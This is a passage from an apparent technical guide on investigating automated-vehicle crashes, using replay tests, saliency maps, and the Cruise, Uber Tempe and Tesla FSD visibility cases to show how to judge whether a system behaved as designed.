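Next, investigators reconstruct the scene from measurements of the road, photographs, weather records and the lorry. Separate sources should agree. If the logged speeds imply that the car travelled 210 m after passing a bridge, but a tape measure gives 190 m, either the speed or the time is wrong.

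The investigators then replay the recorded images through the same version of the detector, with the same settings, image preparation and type of computer. The first run, with nothing changed, should reproduce the logged scores. If the log contains 0.41 where the replay gives 0.63, the investigators have the wrong version or altered images, and any further tests would be of a different system.

Once the replay matches, they change one thing at a time. The car needs 52 m to stop, and the results might look like this:

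| Change | Distance at first detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 m | Hits the lorry at 53 km/h |
| Clean lens instead of a slightly dirty one | 35 m | Hits the lorry at 52 km/h |
| Dark trailer instead of a pale one | 58 m | Stops |
| Previous version of the detector | 61 m | Stops |
| No fog | 95 m | Stops |

The dirt made almost no difference. Any one of the other three changes would have prevented the crash, so none of them was the single real cause. Of the three, the developer controlled only the update. In other crashes, either of two conditions may be enough to blind the detector, so changing just one appears to have no effect. Investigators should also test changing conditions in pairs before they dismiss a factor.

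Running the previous version on the original images is more trustworthy than editing them, because it requires no guesswork about the scene. Painting a dark trailer into an image, or removing fog from it, may add details that themselves affect the detector, so investigators should repeat those tests with a real trailer on a track. Replay works only until the altered system would have braked. After that, the recorded images no longer match what its camera would have recorded, so investigators have to calculate or simulate what follows.

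A replay may give different results each time, for example because the computer drops an image when it is busy, so a single run is very weak evidence. If the car stops in time in 30 of 100 runs with the installed version and in 95 of 100 with the previous one, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 22 to 40 per cent and 89 to 98 per cent. The update clearly made a crash more likely, but the old version might also have crashed, and the new one might have stopped. These intervals cover only the variation between runs, so the report has to give a separate range for errors in the reconstructed scene. It should also state what was recorded, what was calculated and what was assumed.

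### Why a saliency map is weak evidence

An expert may instead offer a picture that seems to show the cause directly. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network. One common kind measures how much the score $f$ changes when a pixel $x_i$ changes very slightly:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient-based saliency map shows how tiny changes to one image would affect the output, which can differ greatly from what caused the output. Suppose a score is the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, where *a* is the evidence from a lorry's wheels and *b* the evidence from its rear lights. If both equal 1, a slight change in either leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank, even though the score would be 0 if both the wheels and the lights were missing.

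A missed lorry is even harder to investigate, because there may be no box whose score the map could explain. If the expert picks a low-scoring box and the map highlights the wall behind the trailer, the wall may have confused the detector, or the method may favour sharp edges. The expert can check by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers and recomputing the map. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image and reveals little about the trained network.

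Staeves and colleagues note that nobody has evaluated the forensic value of explanation methods and that the uncertainty in their results is unquantified, which makes the results hard to defend in court. Most of these methods also need the original input, which may be missing. A language model's written explanation is no better, because it is another output and may not describe the calculation that produced the first. Explanation methods are still useful for choosing what to test. If the map highlights the wall, investigators can change the wall, replay the images, and use the replay rather than the map as evidence.

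### Why the Cruise car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report publicly, with a redacted copy of Exponent's. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

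| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands steering and braking |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
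| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel puts it into a degraded mode, which slows it down |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

A conventional recorder, which keeps five seconds of data, would have left out the first row and, more seriously, the second movement. Timestamps to the nearest second could have preserved the order of the stop and the restart, but not the twentieth of a second between them. Even this record doesn't establish exactly when the Nissan stopped. Koopman found that it could have been anywhere from 0.2 seconds before the taxi's impact to 0.4 seconds after it.

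The second movement was designed behavior. In its recall notice, Cruise (2023) explained that after a collision the car would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The software lost track of her and misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A map error also contributed. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software only detected them briefly and never classified them. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

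Exponent also found that braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided the impact. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the brakes. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). If its brakes took effect after 0.25 seconds and then slowed it at 8 m/s², it would have stopped about 0.3 m short of her. At 6 m/s², it would have hit her at about 8 mph. At about 4.7 m/s², its average deceleration between the impact and the stop, it would have hit her at about 11 mph, although its peak deceleration must have been higher. Exponent had the car's detailed braking data and may well be right, but the finding that earlier braking would have made the impact much slower is more secure than the finding that it would have prevented it.

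Cruise's staff did not have this timeline that night. Within three minutes, the taxi sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Police accepted a copy of that video instead of impounding the taxi, and let Cruise take it. The full 45-second recording was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the rest of the data had uploaded. At 3:45, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath, having worked this out from the remote operators' data.

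More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video and expected officials to see what had happened without an explanation. The video had no sound and showed the dragging in one of its nine camera views. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. The 30-day report did mention it, according to Smith (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise filed its recall on 7 November, according to NHTSA.

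Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead is weaker than the timeline of the crash, which rests largely on recorded data. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. It could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, or which employees had opened the photographs from the scene. It learned of two remote operators, one of whom had described the car as already pulling over, only after Cruise had laid off staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Smith adds that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman found no mention of a methodical plan for preserving evidence beyond downloading the car's data, and recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

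## Judging whether behaviour matched the design and its known limits

A reconstructed timeline establishes what happened. To judge the behaviour, investigators have to compare the timeline with what the developer intended, claimed and knew. They can do this by answering nine questions in order:

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version was running, and was it in control? | Installed software and its hash, mode log, pedal and steering records | Treating "switched on" as "in control" |
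| 2. Were the inputs sound? | Recorded sensor data, calibration records, an independent source | Treating a log without alarms as proof |
| 3. Were conditions inside the stated limits? | The limits in force that day; records of speed, place, weather and light | Using the current manual |
| 4. Were they inside the tested limits? | Test results for each condition | Counting mileage as tests |
| 5. What should the system have done? | Dated requirements, design documents and thresholds | Relying on explanations that engineers give afterwards |
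| 6. Did it do that? | The timeline, and replay on the same version | Inferring a malfunction from the injury |
| 7. Who knew of the limitation, and since when? | Dated test reports, error logs, complaints and messages | Assuming that one employee's knowledge reached the person who decided |
| 8. Did anyone enforce the limit, monitor it and tell the user? | Checks in the software, alerts, manuals, training records | Counting a warning as enforcement |
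| 9. Could a person have compensated? | Sight lines, time available, gaze and alert records | Assuming a perfectly attentive person |

The order matters because an early answer can change what a later one means. If the camera was sending an old image, investigators can't judge the detector by its failure to detect a lorry. An early answer doesn't end the inquiry, though. In the Katy crash, pedal data showed that the driver had overridden the speed control, but not why.

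Many of these records are useful only when paired with others. Staeves and colleagues point out that investigators need the test procedures to interpret the test results. A pass in fog, for example, proves little until the investigator knows how thick the fog was. They also recommend looking for version histories and old audit reports, which can show what state a system was in on a particular date.

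Often only some of the people working for a developer knew about a limitation. Suppose a test engineer finds in March that the detector fails below 150 m of visibility, and a manager who has not seen the result approves the release in May. This is a known limitation because the developer had evidence of it, even though the manager was unaware. The investigator should then find out where the result stopped being passed on.

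### From answers to findings

The answers lead to one or more of eight findings. Responsibility in this table means the duty to explain and fix the problem, not the duty to pay.

| Finding | When it applies | Responsibility | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from design | The system did something other than what its design required | Whoever built, installed or maintained the faulty part | Correct the fault and look for it in other vehicles |
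| Performance insufficiency inside the limits | Nothing was broken, but the system was not capable enough in conditions it was meant to handle | The developer, for its claims and tests, and whoever accepted the error rate | Improve the system or narrow the limits, then test again |
| Specification gap | The design stated no safe behaviour for a foreseeable situation | Whoever wrote and approved the specification | Decide what should happen, then build and test it |
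| Operation beyond a known limit | The developer had evidence of poor performance, and the system ran anyway | The developer if software could have enforced the limit; the user only if they knew of it, could notice the condition and could act | Enforce the limit |
| Operation beyond an unknown limit | Performance was inadequate in an untested condition, and nobody had evidence of it | Depends on whether reasonable testing would have found it | Test the condition, restrict use and warn users |
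| Corrupted input | The data did not represent the world correctly | Whoever supplied or maintained the source, and the developer if an obvious check was missing | Repair the source and add the check |
| Human override | A person's command replaced the system's | Depends on why the person acted and what the design encouraged | Change the controls, alerts or training |
| Not determinable | Evidence is missing or fits several findings | Open for the accident, though often clear for the missing record | Record the missing item in future |

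Several findings can apply to the same accident because a system has many functions and an accident unfolds over time. A badly aligned camera may corrupt the input, a missing comparison with the radar may let the error through, and the driver may then press the wrong pedal. An investigator who stops at the first finding will leave part of the problem unfixed. A previously unknown limit becomes known once the accident is reported, so a second crash in the same condition calls for a different finding.

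"Not determinable" is a legitimate result, but investigators should give the specific reason. "The cause of the missed detection is unknown because the car did not save images" is useful to the next designer in a way that "The cause could not be established" is not.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An Uber vehicle operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains enough evidence to answer most of the nine questions.

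The car was running the same software as the rest of Uber's XC90 fleet, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, too late to affect the crash. Investigators also found that Uber's data on how the car had moved matched recordings from Volvo's modules.

Nothing suggests that the inputs were corrupt. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no failures. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence, but the investigators also examined a playback of the sensor data. It showed that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and the lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before it.

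The conditions were within the stated limits. Uber allowed testing on mapped city roads at up to 45 mph, at any time of day, in most weather. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at just under 45 mph. It is less clear whether the conditions were within the tested limits. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but this is not evidence about people crossing the road unless somebody counted those encounters and checked how the software handled them.

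The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes how the software was meant to treat what it detected. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Three rules turned out to be critical:

- If an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.
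- Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as standing still.
- Pedestrians who were not near a crossing had no goal either. The software might predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and could use their measured speed.

Those rules explain most of the timeline:

| Seconds from impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
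|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| −5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| −4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| −3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| −2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
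| −2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| −1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| −1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency |
| −0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gently |
| 0 | 39 mph | | Impact |

The woman was walking steadily across the road from left to right. For more than four seconds, the software predicted either that she would stand still or that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, and neither prediction put her in front of the car. Each time the software reclassified her, it erased her history and treated her as stationary. Once a classification had lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software assumed she had the goal of a typical vehicle or bicycle.

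The program could have done better without identifying the pedestrian correctly. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 3.6 m towards the car's lane between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, roughly the width of a lane. A program that kept her past positions could have extended that line and predicted that she would walk into the car's path, whether it classified her as a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object.

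### The delay before braking

Uber had also limited how the car could brake. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, without first alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after that, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

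Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, which is a real danger. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the count does not show how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

A rough calculation suggests that a limit on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. At the permitted rate of increase, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², so the car needed about 40 m to stop. Police tests found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

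| Braking from −1.2 seconds | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| At once, within Uber's original limits | 35 mph |
| At once, building up at 20 m/s² per second, a limit Uber adopted later | 23 mph |
| At 0.92 g, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond | 14 mph |

The calculated speeds don't account for the slight slowing already under way for a planned turn, which would lower them by a few miles an hour. Even so, removing the delay would have changed little unless the designers had also allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let brake force build up faster.

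The car braked, or failed to brake, much as its designers intended, according to the NTSB, which found no fault that could explain this behaviour. The three prediction rules also worked as intended. The problem was therefore mainly in the design, and the software could have passed a test against its specification.

The system's classification of the woman changed, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But in describing the design, the NTSB also writes that the system could identify pedestrians and that a pedestrian's location affected the goal it assigned them. Her location therefore explains the failed prediction better than the failed classification. A bicycle at her side, darkness or gaps in the training data might explain the failed classification, but the evidence in the report does not settle it.

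### What Uber knew and what the operator could do

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crossings and trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians while the system was driving, although the NTSB later wrote "occasionally" instead of "routinely" in its analysis. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing there, so the city had presumably foreseen it too.

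A known situation counts as a known limitation only if there is evidence that the system handled it badly. Operators could tag unusual system behaviour on a tablet, so tags from earlier encounters would be the best evidence. Without those tags, the finding that Uber operated beyond a known limit is only probable. The finding of a specification gap is firm even without them, because the situation was foreseeable and the design assigned no goal to a pedestrian in that situation.

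The software let operators switch the system on only on mapped routes. Operators had to judge the weather themselves, and no rule restricted testing where people might cross. Uber relied on the operator to deal with whatever the system could not. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

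Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. The result is more believable because, in tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a real car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

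The operator had a clear view. A police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 m) away. The woman appears in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the recording. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond.

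That estimate seems cautious. It allows the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a braking car travels only about half as far in that time as it would at constant speed. By a rough calculation, full braking from about 1.5 seconds before the impact would also have stopped the car in time.

The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its log contained no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She broke a clear company rule, but Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched video from the camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so it had reason to expect more violations.

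| Finding | Tempe |
|---|---|
| Departure from design | None found in the driving software |
| Performance insufficiency inside the limits | Yes: in 5.6 seconds the system never classified her as a pedestrian |
| Specification gap | Yes: no crossing goal away from crosswalks, and no hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash |
| Operation beyond a known limit | Probable; earlier tags could settle it |
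| Operation beyond an unknown limit | Unlikely, since Uber trained operators for this situation |
| Corrupted input | No evidence |
| Human override | No: the operator intervened too late |
| Not determinable | Why the classification kept changing; whether the gentle slowing began before the operator took the wheel |

Uber's repairs match these findings. The updated software kept an object's history when the classification changed, and could assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing the road. It no longer delayed braking, and it could brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that detected inattention. Most of the software changes were to rules that engineers had written, which retraining a classifier would not have changed.

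Uber then ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. This is encouraging, but the result is Uber's own, and the software contained other changes, so we can't tell which repair made the difference. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. However, it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about false alarms on city roads at 45 mph.

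### Judging a function that nobody wrote down

Investigators could compare the car's behaviour with the critical rules that Uber's engineers had stated. A trained detector has no such rules, so it may seem meaningless to ask whether it behaved as designed when it missed the lorry.

This objection is right about single images. An annotator would have drawn a box around the lorry, so the miss is an error, but every developer expects some errors. Investigators can test the developer's claim about how often the function makes errors and under which conditions. If the developer made no such claim, it cannot later defend the miss as part of the expected error rate.

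Suppose the developer claims that, in fog within the limits, the detector misses one stationary lorry in 1,000. One crash does not refute this. A fleet that meets 100,000 such lorries should miss about 100 of them, and investigators hear about the miss because it caused a crash. The investigator therefore needs the number of comparable events as well as the number of misses. In *n* independent events with a miss rate *p*, the chance of at least three misses is

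$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For 200 comparable events, the chances are:

| Misses in 200 events | If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 87% |
| At least two | 1.7% | 60% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 32% |

Three misses would therefore be very unlikely if the claim were true, and about 285 times as likely if the real rate were 1 in 100. The chance that the claim is true also depends on how good the evidence for it was beforehand, so it is not necessarily 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, so even its lower end is three times the claimed rate. The finding would be a performance insufficiency within the known limits.

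All of this assumes that the investigator chose the 200 events without looking at the results, which is rarely true after a crash. Suppose the fleet's full record contains 3,000 approaches in fog and three misses, which matches the claimed rate. An analyst notices that all three lorries had pale trailers, counts only the 200 approaches to pale trailers, and reports that, at the claimed rate, the chance of at least three misses would be about 1 in 1,000. The pale trailers may be the problem, but any three lorries have something in common. If the analyst had also considered mornings, bends, wet roads and each camera supplier, one of those groups might have looked just as bad by chance.

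If the claim is true and an analyst searches 100 separate groups of 200 events, the chance that at least one group contains three or more misses is about 11 per cent. With 1,000 groups, it is about 68 per cent.

The crash that prompted the search is also a selected case. If the investigator leaves it out, two misses remain in 199 events, and the chance of two or more is about 1.7 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. That is still a reason for concern, but it is much weaker evidence.

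The investigator can reduce the problem by defining "comparable" before counting, preferably using the categories in the developer's written limits. If a pattern appears only after the count, the investigator should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new events. If the detector misses another three pale trailers in 200 new, varied approaches on a track, it no longer matters how the original events were selected.

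Even if the misses are within the claimed rate, someone may still be at fault. The investigator can examine the decision to accept one missed lorry in 1,000 and the evidence behind it.

### Whether a verdict on the component misses the cause

Many safety researchers would consider most of this too narrow. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including the organisation that builds and runs it, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The danger then lies in how the components interact, so engineers who check each one separately may miss it, and an investigator who asks only whether each one worked will report that nothing was wrong.

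The Tempe crash fits this argument well. Discarding an object's history when it is reclassified does little harm if classifications are stable. Delaying braking for a second is less dangerous if another system can brake, and disabling Volvo's system is less dangerous if two people are watching the road. Each decision had a reason, but each relied on protection that another decision had weakened. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to consider these decisions together.

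Kroll and colleagues also warn that a narrow verdict tends to shift blame to the nearest person. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs responsibility for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. After the Tempe crash, the operator faced a charge of negligent homicide. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also listed her failure to monitor the road first, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Yet she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB wrote in the same report that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

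The criticism is persuasive about where an investigation should end, but less so as a reason to skip the component. Kroll and colleagues chose famous disasters to illustrate each lesson, so their examples show that organisational causes can be decisive but not how often they are. An organisational finding can also be too general to act on. Uber's engineers needed the component finding to know what to change before the next drive, because hiring a safety manager the day after the crash would not have stopped the cars from discarding a pedestrian's tracking history whenever the pedestrian's classification changed.

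Component findings also provide evidence for the organisational ones. Investigators could blame "inadequate safety culture" at almost any company after a death, but the explanation becomes testable when they can identify a particular rule, describe the hazard it created, and show that nobody had the job of questioning it. The organisational findings are needed too, because if Uber had corrected the rule and changed nothing else, nobody would have been looking for other hazardous rules.

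Researchers disagree about how to balance front-line errors against higher-level causes. Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, re-examines the Tempe crash from public documents, using a method that looks for hidden weaknesses at every level from the front line to regulators. He notes that some researchers object to concentrating on higher-level causes and want equal attention to front-line errors, and he considers that attitude one of the hidden weaknesses. For learned systems, it seems safer to start with the component and follow each finding upwards, because this keeps the organisational explanation tied to something that demonstrably happened.

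### Hindsight

Once investigators know how an accident ended, the warning signs look obvious. Appicharla, drawing on earlier psychological research, describes two errors that follow. Hindsight bias leads people to exaggerate what others should have foreseen, so they mistake ignorance for foolishness. Outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result, so they condemn a reasonable choice if someone dies and approve a reckless one if nobody does. He also cautions that safety researchers can focus so much on hindsight that they neglect other biases.

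Both errors affect judgments about whether a limitation was known. Suppose the developer's log of erroneous behaviour had 400 open entries before the crash, one of which concerned low sun. After the crash, that entry looks like a clear warning that someone ignored. To judge it fairly, investigators can give the whole log, as it stood the day before, to engineers who have not heard about the crash and ask them to rank the entries by seriousness. If most of them put low sun in the top ten, the developer should have acted. If it ranks 250th, investigators should instead criticise how the developer assessed its risks, or they may find nothing to criticise.

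Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". This is convincing for parts of the crash, since before it happened Uber had taught its operators about pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings and had dismissed operators for using phones. It is less convincing for the exact sequence, in which the classification kept changing, each change erased the woman's tracking history, and the system recognised the emergency too late for the permitted braking to prevent a collision. Testing could have revealed that sequence, but it would not have been obvious from reading the rules one at a time.

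The one-second delay is easy to judge with outcome bias, because the death makes it look indefensible. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. It criticises Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. That combination removed protection that the car's other weaknesses made necessary. Uber could have recognised this problem before the crash from its own design documents.

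## Questions to put to the developer

The developer holds most of the evidence needed to answer the nine questions, and a vague question lets it give an honest but vague answer. If asked "Is the system safe in fog?", it can reply "Yes, with an attentive driver". NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 about its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is much harder to answer vaguely. In it, NHTSA is asking about an allegation and has not concluded that FSD is defective.

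### The case behind the letter

When NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024, it knew of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives an estimated population of 2,410,002 vehicles and describes the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

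When NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026, the number of crashes had risen from four to nine, the agency planned to analyse six more incidents, and the estimated population had grown to 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes a narrower alleged defect in the "degradation detection system", a run-time monitor for poor visibility that Tesla introduced when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The monitor allegedly fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

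The narrower allegation is easier to test, because investigators can check in each case whether the monitor detected the dust and how many seconds before the crash it alerted the driver. Proving that Tesla's cameras have trouble with thick dust would achieve little, since every camera does. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it has reviewed, the monitor either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

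Another question is whether reporting the fatal crash prompted Tesla to update the monitor. The crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, almost seven months later, and began developing the update the next day. The timing makes a connection possible but does not prove it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

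### What the 24 requests establish

NHTSA's first letter in the case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), contained only seven requests, most of them general. Tesla's answers gave the agency names to ask about, such as the "Radar Saves Us" document and a performance measure called "regressions". An investigator should therefore plan for at least two rounds of questions. The 24 requests of the 2026 letter fall into five groups:

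| What the answers would establish | Requests |
|---|---|
| How many cars have FSD, how far they drive and what happened in each crash | 1, 2, 9 |
| What the cameras and the monitor can do in poor visibility | 6, 7, 8, 17 |
| What Tesla tested and how it measured the results | 5, 10, 15 |
| What Tesla changed, and why | 3, 4, 11, 14, 16 |
| What Tesla told drivers, what they understood and how the car kept them attentive | 12, 13, 18 to 24 |

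The definitions that precede the requests matter as much as the requests. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Without such a window, a developer could leave out every crash in which the system switched off, or the driver took over, a second before impact.

NHTSA also changed what counts as reduced visibility. In 2024 it mentioned conditions that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. Read narrowly, that wording could exclude the kind of crash at issue here, in which the monitor missed the fog and the driver made no complaint. The 2026 definition adds conditions identified in a later assessment.

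In request 7, NHTSA asks Tesla to sort conditions into four lists: those that may reduce FSD's ability to detect and plan a path, those it recognises and tolerates, those it recognises and responds to by handing over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. Investigators can check the lists against one another. For example, if fog is on the first list, it must also be on at least one of the others, perhaps with light and thick fog on different lists. A condition on the "cannot recognise" list is a known limitation from the date of the evidence for it. If that list is empty, Tesla is claiming that the monitor recognises every relevant condition, which a single well-documented crash could refute.

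For each condition that leads to a handover, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise the obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to reach the decision, the alert and the disengagement. Teslarati reported that after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the agency asked how Tesla's system determined that camera input was "compromised or degraded" and how it communicated the problem. A developer could have answered those earlier questions by describing the software, but needs measurements to answer the 2026 version properly.

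Request 8 covers the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. An investigator can use those distances to repeat the earlier fog calculation and find the speed above which the car depends on the driver to notice an obstacle before the system does.

Other investigators can avoid two weaknesses in this request. A maximum distance may reflect only the system's best performance, so it is better to ask for the distance at which the system detects the object in, for example, 99 per cent of approaches. The list also omits airborne dust, one of the conditions under investigation. However, NHTSA does provide for the case where no such measurements exist: Tesla must then supply comparable test data or, if it has none, explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions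 and on what basis.

**Test data.** In request 15, NHTSA asks about two versions of the monitor's software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each set, the threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct detections and missed detections. Ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe would show what Tesla's annotators mean by terms such as "fog".

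NHTSA does not explicitly ask for the error counts to be separate for each condition. Suppose a monitor has these results, which are invented:

| Condition | Test examples | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1,200 | 1,128 | 94% |
| Glare | 760 | 660 | 87% |
| Dust | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |

A developer could truthfully report 1,800 detections, 200 misses and 40 examples of dust without revealing that the monitor missed most of the dust examples. The follow-up question is how many detections and misses there were in each condition.

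Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in an earlier version and no longer does. On that definition, a monitor that has never detected dust cannot regress on dust, so a report of "no regressions" would be true even though the monitor still could not detect dust. The number of regressions can also fall because somebody narrowed the definition. Request 5 therefore covers the current definition, all earlier ones, the method of calculation, any comparisons between versions, and any tests in poor visibility before and after the move to cameras alone.

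**Reasons for changes.** Request 11 covers each relevant change to FSD, including those that may reach cars within the next 120 days. For each change, NHTSA asks for the reason, where it originated, the expected and actual reduction in crashes, and whether Tesla intends to file a recall. It also asks for the creation date, author and editing history of every document. These details help establish who knew of a limitation and when they learned of it, and they are hard to reconstruct later.

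Request 14 concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but it may also have wanted to annoy its customers less. Any studies or measurements behind the decision would help to distinguish these motives. Request 16 concerns a related trade-off. It asks how Tesla reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the monitor missed more real hazards as a result.

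Some answers can be checked against claims made elsewhere. NHTSA's closing summary of its preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, the distances in request 8 should be about the same for glare as for clear air in cars with the update.

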